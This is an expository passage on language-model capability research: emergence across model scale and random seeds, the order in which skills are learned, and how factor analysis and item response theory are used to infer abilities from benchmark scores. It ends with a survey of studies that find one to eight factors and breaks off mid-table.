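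The sorting itself probably accounts for some of the pattern, because Wu and Lo measured difficulty with the same smaller models whose trends they then plotted. Suppose models grow more confident with compute, but their choices are unrelated to the right answer. Questions where they happen to lean towards the right option would go into the easy group, and questions where they lean towards a wrong one would go into the hard group. The two groups' trends would then diverge as confidence grew, with no change in ability. Measuring difficulty on half of the models and plotting the other half would remove the part of this effect due to chance, but not the part due to biases the models share.

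Wu and Lo also used the trends to forecast the take-off. They fitted one curve to the easiest third of questions and another to the hardest third, using only models below the take-off point, and averaged the two. On three tasks, the average predicted the later rise better than a single S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy. However, they chose the flexibility of each curve after seeing the shapes it had to fit, so success on a new task would be more convincing. Their data give the scoring objection mixed support. Under the continuous score, performance on the Persian question-answering task improved smoothly, but performance on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply.

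### The same skill in different training runs

More recent work has trained the same model many times, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's initial parameters and often the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into two clusters, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. A curve with one run per size jumps if the run at one size is in the failing cluster and the run at the next size is in the succeeding one. Across all seeds, the most common accuracy jumped as size increased, while the average accuracy and the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose mostly gradually.

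These results contradict parts of both positions in the debate about emergence. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them. But the skill did not appear at a single scale. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded. For a skill like this, an entry scale describes a distribution of training runs, and training one model per size gives a poor estimate of it.

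Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers took Qwen2.5, an open model with half a billion parameters, and randomly reset its last attention layer and its output layer. They then trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, using 80 different seeds. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the models formed two clusters. One got almost no answers right, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The loss was bimodal too. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scored about 25% or better on the same mixture. However, the models in the lower cluster had failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the skill that appeared abruptly was following that format, although MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge.

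Variation between seeds may also explain some U-shaped curves. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found ranges of model size over which average accuracy fell with scale because fewer runs succeeded, even though the average among successful runs kept rising. With only one run per model, as is typical of public releases, researchers can't distinguish this from a skill that really gets worse.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar variation in language models trained from scratch. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. One task was to continue a number sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt. Some of the smaller models never learned to do it, but all the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models did. Larger models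 learned it earlier on average, though models of the same size learned it at very different points in training. In the run they plotted, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive saved checkpoints, which are 1,000 steps apart for most of training. Three other tasks gave similar results.

So Michaud and colleagues were right to worry about seeds, but their worry covers two separate possibilities. A sudden gain within a run can be real even if its timing is largely luck. With one run per size, an analyst couldn't tell how much of a difference between two sizes came from scale. Wang and colleagues, however, report that the loss on a given token dropped at nearly the same time in three separate runs. This result is hard to compare directly with that of Baherwani and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues show only a few representative tokens,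 and chance may matter less for ordinary tokens than for the specific skills Baherwani and colleagues tested.

### The order in which skills appear

Even if the timing varies, models might learn skills in the same order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis, and add that composite skills should appear no earlier than their parts. They wrote 91 short tasks, 53 simple and 38 composite. For example, turning "run" into "running" and converting text to capitals are simple tasks, and turning "run" into "RUNNING" combines them. Some tasks have nearly 200 questions, but others have as few as five or ten, so measurements of when a model reaches a fixed accuracy on those are rather noisy.

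The researchers tracked these tasks through the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters from four families: OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia. They count nine models, although their main table of correlations covers ten. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%, ranked the tasks by when each model learned them, and compared the rankings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The models learned early to copy text and resolve simple coreference (working out whom a pronoun refers to). They then learned to change letter case, alter word endings and translate, roughly in that order, and learned many harder tasks later.

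The agreement depends on how one defines "learned". When a task counted as learned once a model reached half of its own best accuracy, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and for one pair of models it was only 0.09. Liu and colleagues defend the fixed threshold by arguing that a weak model can reach half of a very low best score without being able to do the task. That is reasonable, but their method also places all the tasks a model never learns together at the end of its ranking. If most models fail the same tasks, this alone raises the correlation. A largely shared order would also appear if a single ability were growing and the tasks differed only in difficulty.

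The evidence on composites was weaker. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it appeared before one part, and in three it appeared before both. All three involved giving the first letter of a text.

Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, a single-author preprint, reanalysed the part of these data that is public, which covers four models, and argued that the order of threshold crossings mixes several causes. Suppose that the loss on a task is E + C·x^(−α), where x measures scale and E is the floor. It crosses a threshold ε at

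x = (C / (ε − E))^(1/α)

The crossing point thus depends on the floor, the coefficient, the exponent and the threshold. For example, suppose two tasks have floors of zero, but the first has C = 1 and α = 0.5 while the second has C = 10 and α = 1. At a threshold of 0.5, the first task crosses at x = 4 and the second at x = 20. At a threshold of 0.05, the first crosses at x = 400 and the second at x = 200, so the order reverses even though the curves are the same.

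Wang also asked whether models agree more about the order of two tasks when one is part of the other. He ranked tasks by their average accuracy over training, which needs no threshold. Pairs of models agreed on the order of a composite and one of its parts 91% of the time, but agreed on two unrelated simple tasks only 78% of the time. This comparison isn't quite fair, because a composite and a simple task usually differ more in difficulty than two simple tasks do. When Wang kept the composite in both cases and compared its own parts with other simple tasks, agreement was only 3 percentage points higher for its own parts, with a resampling range from −3.5 to 9.3. When he ranked tasks by the moment of steepest improvement instead, agreement was 7 points lower for its own parts.

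These contrasts measure agreement between models, so they don't establish whether parts reach a given accuracy before their composites. Wang checked that separately on 29 tasks. Depending on the accuracy threshold, parts came no later than their composites in 63% to 69% of comparisons. Many of those were ties, and where one task clearly came first, it was the part only 25% to 28% of the time. The design of the tasks seems to explain much of this. At one checkpoint, an OLMo-2 model scored 0.81 on a composite that required the first letter in capitals but 0.07 on giving the first letter alone, apparently because the simple task accepted a narrower range of answers. Six composites weren't really composite. For example, reversing a single letter changes nothing, so a task that lowercases a letter and then reverses it tests only lowercasing. With four models, the reanalysis can't rule out a compositional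 order, but a fair test of one would have to give parts and composites the same answer format and keep the prompts fixed throughout training.

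## How does factor analysis get from a table of results to abilities?

Curves for individual tasks show when performance on each task improves, but not which tasks draw on the same ability. In factor analysis, the analyst looks for groups of related tasks using the correlations between the columns of a response matrix. The analyst builds the matrix, computes the correlations, decides how many factors to keep, estimates the loadings, rotates the factors and names them. Computing the correlations is arithmetic, but every other step involves choices.

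### From scores to correlations

*From Benchmarks to Skills*, a typical case, uses a matrix with 60 language models as rows and 44 benchmarks as columns. The researchers averaged each model's results over three wordings of the prompt, then standardized every column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A standardized score of 1 means the model is one standard deviation above the average of the 60 models on that benchmark. The correlation between two benchmarks is the average, over models, of the product of their standardized scores.

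Standardizing removes information about how hard a benchmark is and how widely its scores vary. Factor analysis therefore uses only how each model scores relative to the others, and the same benchmarks could correlate differently in another set of models. A benchmark on which every model gets the same score has no correlation with any other benchmark, so it drops out of the analysis.

In an invented example, two benchmarks test mathematics and two test reading. Benchmarks on the same subject correlate at 0.8, and benchmarks on different subjects at 0.5.

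| | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maths 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reading 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Reading 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |

The common factor model explains such a table by assuming that each score is a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors, plus something specific to the benchmark:

x_j = λ_j1·f_1 + λ_j2·f_2 + … + λ_jK·f_K + e_j

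Here x_j is a model's standardized score on benchmark j, the f's are its positions on the K factors, and the λ's are the benchmark's loadings. The last term, e_j, usually goes by the name of error, but it also includes any skill that only benchmark j requires. These specific terms must be uncorrelated with the factors and with each other, which is the counterpart of local independence. If the factors are also uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the correlation between benchmarks i and j is

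r_ij = λ_i1·λ_j1 + λ_i2·λ_j2 + … + λ_iK·λ_jK

A benchmark's squared loadings add up to its communality, the share of its variance that the factors explain. The rest of the variance is its uniqueness.

### How many factors?

Most rules for choosing the number of factors start from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. It then finds the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The eigenvalues are the variances of these sums, and they add up to the number of columns. In the example, the sum of all four benchmarks has an eigenvalue of 2.8, the contrast between mathematics and reading has 0.8, and the difference within each pair has 0.2.

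Kaiser's rule is to keep components with eigenvalues above 1, because a component below that accounts for less variance than a single benchmark. In the example, this gives one factor, even though the benchmarks were constructed as two pairs. It would give two only if the correlation between the pairs were below 0.4. *From Benchmarks to Skills* combined Kaiser's rule with a requirement that the factors account for 85% of the variance. These criteria disagree in the example, because one component accounts for only 70% of the variance, while two account for 90%. Another old method, the scree test, is to look for a gap between large and small eigenvalues, but the example has a drop after the first eigenvalue and another after the second, so the test could support either one factor or two.

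Parallel analysis replaces the fixed cut-off with a comparison against noise. In the usual version, described by Dobriban and Owen (2017) in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, the analyst shuffles each column of the table separately. This keeps every benchmark's scores but breaks the link between a model's results on different benchmarks, so the eigenvalues of the shuffled table show how large a factor can look by chance. After repeating the shuffle many times, the analyst keeps the first factor if the real first eigenvalue exceeds, say, 95% of the shuffled first eigenvalues. The analyst then compares the second eigenvalue with the shuffled second eigenvalues, and continues in this way until a factor fails the test.

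This method does well in simulations, but it too misses the second factor in the example. The eigenvalues of four unrelated columns all lie near 1, and the second largest is seldom as low as 0.8. Shuffling a column preserves its whole variance, including the part that comes from a strong first factor, so the noise level for later factors is too high. Dobriban and Owen call this problem shadowing. In the simulations of *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020), shadowing occurred only when one signal was more than four times as strong as the other. Educational tests commonly have a strong overall ability factor, as Dobriban and Owen point out, and analyses of language models tend to find one too.

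Their remedy, called deflation, subtracts the first factor before testing for the second. In the example, this leaves each column with a variance of 0.3, so shuffled columns have eigenvalues near 0.3 and the second factor, whose eigenvalue is 0.8, easily passes. But subtracting the second factor leaves each column with a variance of 0.1, so the next eigenvalue, 0.2, would also pass, although nothing in the example corresponds to a third ability. Dobriban and Owen warn that deflation can keep too many factors in this way, so they propose a stricter version that keeps a factor only if including it makes the reconstructed data more accurate. On human genetic data, they judged this version more accurate than the others, though conservative.

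Fit indices measure how well a given number of factors reproduces the correlations. The simplest is the root mean square residual, the typical gap between an observed correlation and the one the loadings imply. In the example, the best single factor by least squares has four equal loadings of 0.77, which imply a correlation of 0.6 between any two benchmarks. The observed correlations differ from this by 0.2 within the pairs and by 0.1 across them, so the index is 0.14. *How do we measure attention?*, a factor analysis of neuropsychological tests, gives 0.05 as the limit for a good fit and 0.08 for an acceptable one, so one factor clearly fails. Two factors fit perfectly, but this proves little. They have seven free loadings after allowing for rotation and only six correlations to reproduce, so a fair test would need more benchmarks.

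More elaborate indices account for the number of free parameters. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), for example, measures misfit per degree of freedom, and values below 0.06 usually count as good. Even these indices don't always determine how many factors to keep. In *French cross-cultural adaptation and validation of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer's Disease scale*, the RMSEA was 0.085 with one factor, 0.062 with two, 0.015 with three and 0 with four. Parallel analysis also suggested four. The researchers still preferred three, because two of the four factors rested on only two questions each and another was hard to interpret.

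A more direct check is to see how well different numbers of factors predict held-out results. In *Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis*, Owen and Wang (2015) hold out the cells where a random set of rows meets a random set of columns, then predict them from the rest of the table. The predictions get worse if there are too few factors to capture the real structure, or so many that they fit noise. But the best number for prediction can be smaller than the true number, because some factors are strong enough to detect but too weak to estimate accurately, and including them makes the predictions worse. A sub-ability that only a few benchmarks need could easily be one of these factors.

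### Why ordinary likelihood tests fail

A statistician might choose the number of factors with a likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable the data are under the best one-factor and two-factor solutions. An extra factor never lowers this probability, so the test must compare the gain with what chance alone would produce. The standard theory, Wilks' theorem, describes these chance gains with a chi-squared distribution.

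Chen, Moustaki and Zhang (2020) show in *A Note on Likelihood Ratio Tests for Models with Latent Variables* that the theorem does not hold here. They generated 5,000 datasets from a one-factor model, each with 5,000 observations of six variables. A test designed to wrongly reject the one-factor model for 5% of such datasets rejected it for 10.8%. An analyst relying on this test would find a second ability that doesn't exist about twice as often as intended.

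The cause is a symmetry in which reversing the sign of every loading on a factor leaves the implied correlations unchanged. If the second factor doesn't exist, its true loadings are all zero, and small positive loadings fit exactly as well as negative loadings of the same size. The likelihood is therefore flat at the true value, so to a first approximation the data carry no information about the second factor's loadings. Wilks' theorem requires such information for every parameter.

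Comparing the one-factor solution with a saturated model, which leaves all the correlations free, avoids this problem. In the same simulations, the results matched the theory almost exactly. This test can show that one factor isn't enough, but not that two would be. For right-or-wrong items, a saturated model needs a separate probability for every possible pattern of answers. Twenty items have over a million possible patterns, far more than there are AI models to test.

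### Estimating the loadings

*From Benchmarks to Skills* estimated its loadings by principal axis factoring. This method first replaces the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with a guess for each benchmark's communality. The largest eigenvalues of the altered matrix and their eigenvectors give loadings. The sum of each benchmark's squared loadings is its new communality, and the process repeats until the communalities settle. With two factors and equal starting guesses, the communalities in the example settle at 0.8. All four benchmarks load 0.81 on the first factor. On the second, the mathematics benchmarks load 0.39 and the reading benchmarks −0.39.

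PCA leaves the 1s on the diagonal. It "assumes the total variance is equivalent to common variance" (*Dimensionality Reduction in Surrogate Modeling*), whereas factor analysis sets aside a unique part of each variable's variance. The first two principal components of the example have loadings of 0.84 and ±0.45. These imply a correlation of 0.9 within each pair instead of 0.8, because the components have absorbed half of the variance that belongs to single benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* rejected PCA for this reason, since one benchmark with erratic scores could dominate a component. The difference matters less when each factor has many benchmarks. PCA is a reasonable way to summarize a table, but its components don't estimate causes that several benchmarks share.

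### Rotation

Each benchmark in the example is a point on a plane, with its two loadings as coordinates. Rotating the axes changes the coordinates, but not the distances and angles that determine the correlations. *Development and Validation of a Scale for Measuring Instructors' Attitudes* (2010) notes that any solution with more than one factor has infinitely many orientations that explain the data equally well. Researchers usually choose one with simple structure, in which each benchmark loads heavily on one factor and hardly at all on the others.

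Varimax, the most popular method, keeps the factors uncorrelated and makes the squared loadings on each factor as unequal as possible. *Principal Component Analysis versus Factor Analysis* (2021) describes the procedure as taking two factors at a time and turning their axes only if this improves the result. In the example, Varimax turns the axes by 45 degrees, which produces a mathematics factor and a reading factor. Each benchmark loads 0.84 on its own factor and 0.30 on the other, because uncorrelated factors can't otherwise account for the correlation of 0.5 between the mathematics and reading benchmarks.

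Oblique rotations remove these leftover loadings by letting the factors correlate. Promax, for example, starts from a varimax solution and then lets the axes move away from right angles. *How do we measure attention?* used an oblique rotation, reasoning that truly independent factors would be unrealistic because all its tests measured some aspect of cognition. The same argument seems to apply to language models. *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2026) scored rotations on simplicity and interpretability. Varimax did worse than the best alternatives on a classic set of 24 mental tests, whose four group factors are correlated.

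The table below gives four ways to describe the example. All of them reproduce every correlation exactly, apart from rounding.

| Description | Loadings of each maths benchmark | Loadings of each reading benchmark | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors, unrotated | 0.81, 0.39 | 0.81, −0.39 | 0 |
| Two factors, varimax | 0.84, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.84 | 0 |
| Two correlated factors | 0.89, 0 | 0, 0.89 | 0.625 |
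| One general factor and two pair factors | 0.71, 0.55, 0 | 0.71, 0, 0.55 | 0 |

With correlated factors, two benchmarks from the same pair have a correlation of 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.8, and two from different pairs have a correlation of 0.89 × 0.625 × 0.89 = 0.5. In the last row, two benchmarks from different pairs share only the general factor, so their correlation is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5. Two from the same pair also share a pair factor, which adds 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3 and brings their correlation to 0.8.

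These descriptions imply different things about language models. In the fourth, a general ability contributes to all four benchmarks, and mathematics and reading each add something separate. In the third, there are just two abilities, which tend to develop together, perhaps because developers who invest more in one also invest more in the other. The data cannot favour either description, so they don't even determine whether there are two factors or three. If both correlated factors load 0.79 on a general factor, this explains their correlation of 0.625 and turns the third description into the fourth.

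A bifactor model combines a general factor with group factors, while in a second-order model the general factor acts through the group factors. *Full-information item bifactor model for mathematical ability assessment* explains that the second-order model is a more constrained version of the bifactor model. The two can therefore fit larger tables differently, which gives some basis for choosing between them. The choice may matter little for ranking test-takers on the general factor. *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* extracted a general factor from the same data in several ways, and most versions correlated with one another at about 0.9 or higher. However, two bifactor versions that gave more weight to one group of symptoms correlated with the rest at only 0.69 to 0.92.

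The choice matters more when researchers relate the factors to a variable outside the table, such as training compute. *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors* proves that a bifactor model with equal loadings has no unique solution once every factor may correlate with an outside variable. In the four-benchmark example, suppose the mathematics benchmarks correlate with the logarithm of compute at 0.6 and the reading benchmarks at 0.5. The general factor might correlate with log compute at 0.71 and the mathematics factor at 0.18, while the reading factor is unrelated to it. Or the general factor might correlate at 0.85 and the reading factor at −0.18, while the mathematics factor is unrelated. Both solutions predict the same correlations between the benchmarks and log compute, but only the first implies that compute gives mathematics an extra boost.

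Rohe and Zeng (2020) argue in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* that the choice of rotation need not be arbitrary, because varimax rotation extracts real information from the data, which makes the factors easier to interpret. We can't tell rotations apart from correlations alone, but we can use the shape of the distribution if the factors aren't normally distributed. For instance, if most models score near zero on a factor and a few score very high, the models spread out along particular directions that varimax can detect. This requires enough models to reveal the shape, and it works only if the true factors are close to independent.

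### Naming the factors

Analysts name a factor by looking for what its highest-loading columns have in common. *Factor Analysis*, a guide for researchers in medical education, treats a loading above 0.30 as a moderate correlation between an item and a factor. *From Benchmarks to Skills* gave summaries of the highest-loading tasks to two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which proposed the names. One factor grouped a mathematics benchmark with a benchmark that scores the faithfulness of summaries. It was named "precision and fidelity", on the reasoning that both demand exact output. That is plausible, but another analyst might attribute the shared variation to strict marking.

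Names also depend on the rotation. In the example, an analyst would probably call the unrotated factors "general ability" and "mathematics rather than reading", and the varimax factors "mathematics" and "reading". A name can be wrong under every rotation. The bAbI items all looked like deduction puzzles, but they clustered by answer word. Researchers sometimes guard against such errors by specifying in advance which benchmarks should load on which factor and testing that pattern, a procedure called confirmatory factor analysis. However, *Risky Business* points out that analysts often revise a rejected pattern and test it again, which is likely to end in an adequate fit. A pattern reached this way needs to be confirmed on a new set of models.

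### Right-or-wrong items

The common factor model suits benchmark averages, but for single items scored 0 or 1 a weighted sum can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Item response theory avoids this by passing the sum through the logistic curve. The two-parameter model gives the chance of a right answer as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the language model's ability, b the item's difficulty and a its discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance rises. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted this model to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks, and found that many of the items with low discrimination had wrong answer labels.

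The multidimensional form replaces the single ability with several:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a_1θ_1 + … + a_Kθ_K − b)))

Each item now has one discrimination per ability, and these serve as loadings. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. If a_1 = 2, a_2 = 1 and b = 2, a model with abilities of 1 and 0 has a 50% chance of success, as does a model with abilities of 0 and 2. Such compensation is unrealistic for an item that needs several skills at once, because a model that lacks any one of them will fail.

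Truong and Koyejo make the link to factor analysis explicit by imagining a hidden continuous response behind each answer. This response equals the weighted sum of abilities minus b, plus random noise, and the answer is right if the response is above zero. In the logistic model, the noise has variance π²/3, or about 3.29. With one ability of variance 1, the loading is the correlation between the ability and the hidden response, which is a/√(a² + 3.29). A discrimination of a = 1.81 therefore corresponds to a loading of 0.71, like those on the general factor in the example.

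Tetrachoric correlation uses the same idea for pairs of items, but with a normal distribution. It assumes that the two hidden responses are jointly normal and that each answer is right when its response exceeds a threshold. It then estimates the correlation between the hidden responses from the shares of models that pass both items, only one, or neither. If half of the models pass each item and the hidden responses correlate at 0.8, about 40% of the models pass both, and the ordinary correlation between the columns of 0s and 1s is only 0.59. With the same pass rates, a hidden correlation of 0.5 shrinks to 0.33. Ordinary correlations shrink further when one item is much easier than the other, which can create spurious factors. Tetrachoric correlations correct for this shrinkage if the normality assumption holds, but they can be unstable in small populations. For example, if no model passes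 the harder item while failing the easier one, the estimate rises to 1.

The problem of surplus factors carries over to these models. Suzuki (2026), in *Singularities of Multidimensional Item Response Models*, shows that if the true model has j abilities and M items, the data can determine at most Mj + M − j(j − 1)/2 parameters to a first approximation, however many abilities the analyst fits. For example, fitting two abilities to six items that depend on only one involves 18 parameters, of which the data determine 12. This leaves six directions in parameter space undetermined, one from rotation and five from the surplus ability. The usual justification for AIC and BIC, two popular scores that penalize extra parameters, assumes that no such directions exist, so neither can be automatically trusted to choose the number of abilities. Even with the right number, the data may not determine every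 parameter. Suzuki shows that when each item depends on only one ability, each ability needs at least three items to avoid this problem.

Held-out prediction doesn't depend on this theory, but its results depend on what the researchers hold out. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) fitted a general factor and several others to most of their 65 language models. They then tested the remaining models on as few as 16 items and predicted their scores on 112 tasks where those models had no results. The average error was below 7 percentage points, and the multidimensional version predicted better than the one-dimensional one. Hofmann and colleagues found that multidimensional models did worse than a separate one-dimensional model for each benchmark. The two results are compatible, because separate scales already allow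 a language model to be strong on one benchmark and weak on another.

In *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, Shang, Tang and He (2026) held out questions within each task type and predicted the answers from the questions' wording. A Rasch-style model with one ability per task type must rank the language models in the same order on every question of a given type. Their multidimensional version ranked them more accurately, which suggests that the order varies even within a task type. However, they compared the methods at the 90th percentile of accuracy across questions, so the result mainly concerns the questions that each method predicted best. When they trained on one task type and tested on another, accuracy varied widely.

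## How many abilities have factor analyses of language models found?

Published factor analyses of language models have found between one and eight abilities. Models that do well on one capability test tend to do well on the others, and most studies find that a single factor explains a large part of the variance. The studies disagree mainly about how many smaller factors to keep in addition to it.

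### One dominant factor

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) report evidence for a single factor, the simplest result. They analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, which tests models from many developers in the same way. They used parallel analysis to choose the number of factors and principal axis factoring to estimate the loadings. The single factor explained 75% of the total variance, and all ten benchmarks loaded above 0.76 on it.

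Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, also found one factor, using a July 2026 snapshot of the same leaderboard. Zhu wanted to know whether four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as GDPval, measure anything that academic tests don't. The snapshot had 421 usable rows, some of them the same model at different reasoning settings, but only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a possible 12, or 79% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept only that factor. Zhu also extracted three factors after adjusting the scores for release date, and the four work benchmarks loaded on the same one. But the three factors were closely related, with two of the correlations between them at about 0.7, and they didn't meet the rule Zhu had set in advance for keeping them.

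The largest of these studies, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), found something besides the general factor. It started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Nine of its twelve tests came from MMLU. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people taking cognitive tests. Ilić and Gignac had predicted a general factor above four abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence: reasoning with novel problems, mathematical knowledge, reading, and specialist knowledge. This factor model failed because its best solution included negative variances, which are impossible.

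They then derived a structure from the data. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly. A two-factor model wasn't much better, since one test had an implausible loading of 1.07 and the factors correlated at 0.78. Ilić and Gignac settled on a bifactor model, with a general factor for all twelve tests and one group factor for the knowledge and reading tests. The general factor explained 66% of the variance. The bifactor model fitted well by most indices, but only after they allowed three pairs of tests to share extra variance, and they chose it after seeing the other models fail. Two larger samples gave similar results, but they overlapped with the main one, so the structure still needs to be tested on new language models.

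Principal component analysis gives similar results. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component has only positive weights and explains about half of the variance across a varied set of benchmarks created since 2023. The second component is borderline under parallel analysis. It gives positive weights to benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so it may reflect one developer's priorities. It also depends on estimated scores, because many scores were missing and Epoch AI filled each gap using the most similar models.

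Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant component. The "deep" explanation is that a single underlying ability improves performance on tasks that seem unrelated. The "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same under both. The second component slightly favours the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If that explanation is right, a dominant factor is compatible with many sub-abilities that happen to rise together.

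*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. Among the 19 models with complete scores on five of the benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance.

### Three abilities, or eight

An earlier paper, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), instead found three factors, which the researchers named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests. The models ranged from 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters and included GPT-3 and InstructGPT, its successor trained to follow instructions. The researchers chose the number of factors using the Hull method, which weighs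 better fit against extra complexity.

Burnell and colleagues acknowledged that their factor model fitted poorly, with an RMSEA of 0.26, far above the usual limit of 0.06. They also ran a Bayesian factor analysis that estimates the number of factors from the data and assigns each task to at most one factor. It also found three factors, with mostly the same tasks in each. This makes it less likely that the result depends on the choice of method, but both analyses used the same 29 language models.

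A few of those models strongly influenced the results. On the reasoning factor, the two largest InstructGPT models scored 3.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, while the next highest model scored 1.0. Those two models account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores. The smallest InstructGPT model scored 4 standard deviations below the mean on language modelling and accounts for 56% of the variance in those scores. The reasoning factor may therefore describe whatever set two unusual models apart. The loadings are consistent with this interpretation. Tests of social bias, truthfulness and recognizing toxic comments all loaded above 0.8 on reasoning, while two deductive reasoning tasks loaded at only 0.40 and 0.28. Burnell and colleagues suggest that the bias and truthfulness tests require models to reason instead of repeating stored associations. These may instead be the tests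 on which a large model gained most from InstructGPT's training.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* found eight factors in the results of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. It named them general language understanding, entailment and bias, comprehension of long documents, instruction following, specialist question answering, social and ethical judgement, precision and fidelity, and graduate-level reasoning. Some are much better defined than others. Nine benchmarks load at 0.78 or more on general language understanding, but none loads above 0.38 on social and ethical judgement.

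*From Benchmarks to Skills* tested whether its eight factors were stable. With six or seven factors, some of the skills merged or disappeared. With nine or ten, the original eight were still recognizable, rotating by at most 26 degrees. Removing a random 30% of the models rotated the factors by less than 14 degrees. This is a fairly weak test, because the remaining 70% were also used to find the original factors. Comparing factors from two separate halves of the models would be stricter. The paper claims that eight factors balance statistical support, stability and ease of interpretation, not that eight is the only correct number.

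### Starting from single questions

All these studies analyse scores on whole tests. Two others start from answers to individual items, and both include safety tests, which measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and tells the truth.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, first fitted a separate IRT model to each of eight safety benchmarks. This gave every model one estimated ability per benchmark, and they then factor-analysed these abilities for 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They kept three:

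- Refusal strictness. Three benchmarks of harmful requests load on one end of this factor, and a benchmark that penalizes refusing harmless requests loads on the other.
- Truthfulness, which is unrelated to refusal strictness (their correlation is 0.01).
- Contextual harm, which correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65.

Safety benchmarks have no general factor on which they all load positively, because refusing more can raise a model's score on one benchmark and lower it on another. The third factor is the least certain. It is based on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight that detect refusals by matching fixed phrases. The others use language models, classifiers or a text-similarity score. The third factor might therefore reflect a shared scoring method rather than a kind of harm. One version of parallel analysis would have kept only two factors.

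*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, fits multidimensional item response theory directly to the answers of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without using information about what each benchmark is supposed to measure. It found two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety, and repeated runs gave the same two. Estimated reasoning ability correlated at 0.97 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Scores on six benchmarks of harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) correlated with the safety dimension at 0.84 to 0.91 in absolute value.

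Some benchmarks turned out to measure something other than what their label suggests. BBQ, which tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, correlated with reasoning at 0.85 and hardly at all with safety. In one of its questions, a grandfather and grandson try to book a taxi, and a model can answer wrongly by losing track of who did what. There were also differences within benchmarks, which an analysis of whole-benchmark scores could not have found. HarmBench as a whole aligned with safety, but its questions asking for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, aligned with it much less.

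Ai2 also tested the model on answers that weren't used to fit it. It predicted 79% of them correctly, compared with 70% for a method that assumes a language model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. Much of that gain could come from accounting for how hard each question is, so the result doesn't show that two dimensions are better than one.

### Why the counts differ

The table below sets the studies side by side.

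| Study | Models | Tests | Method and rule for the number of factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Factor analysis, Hull method | Three correlated factors, 82% of variance |
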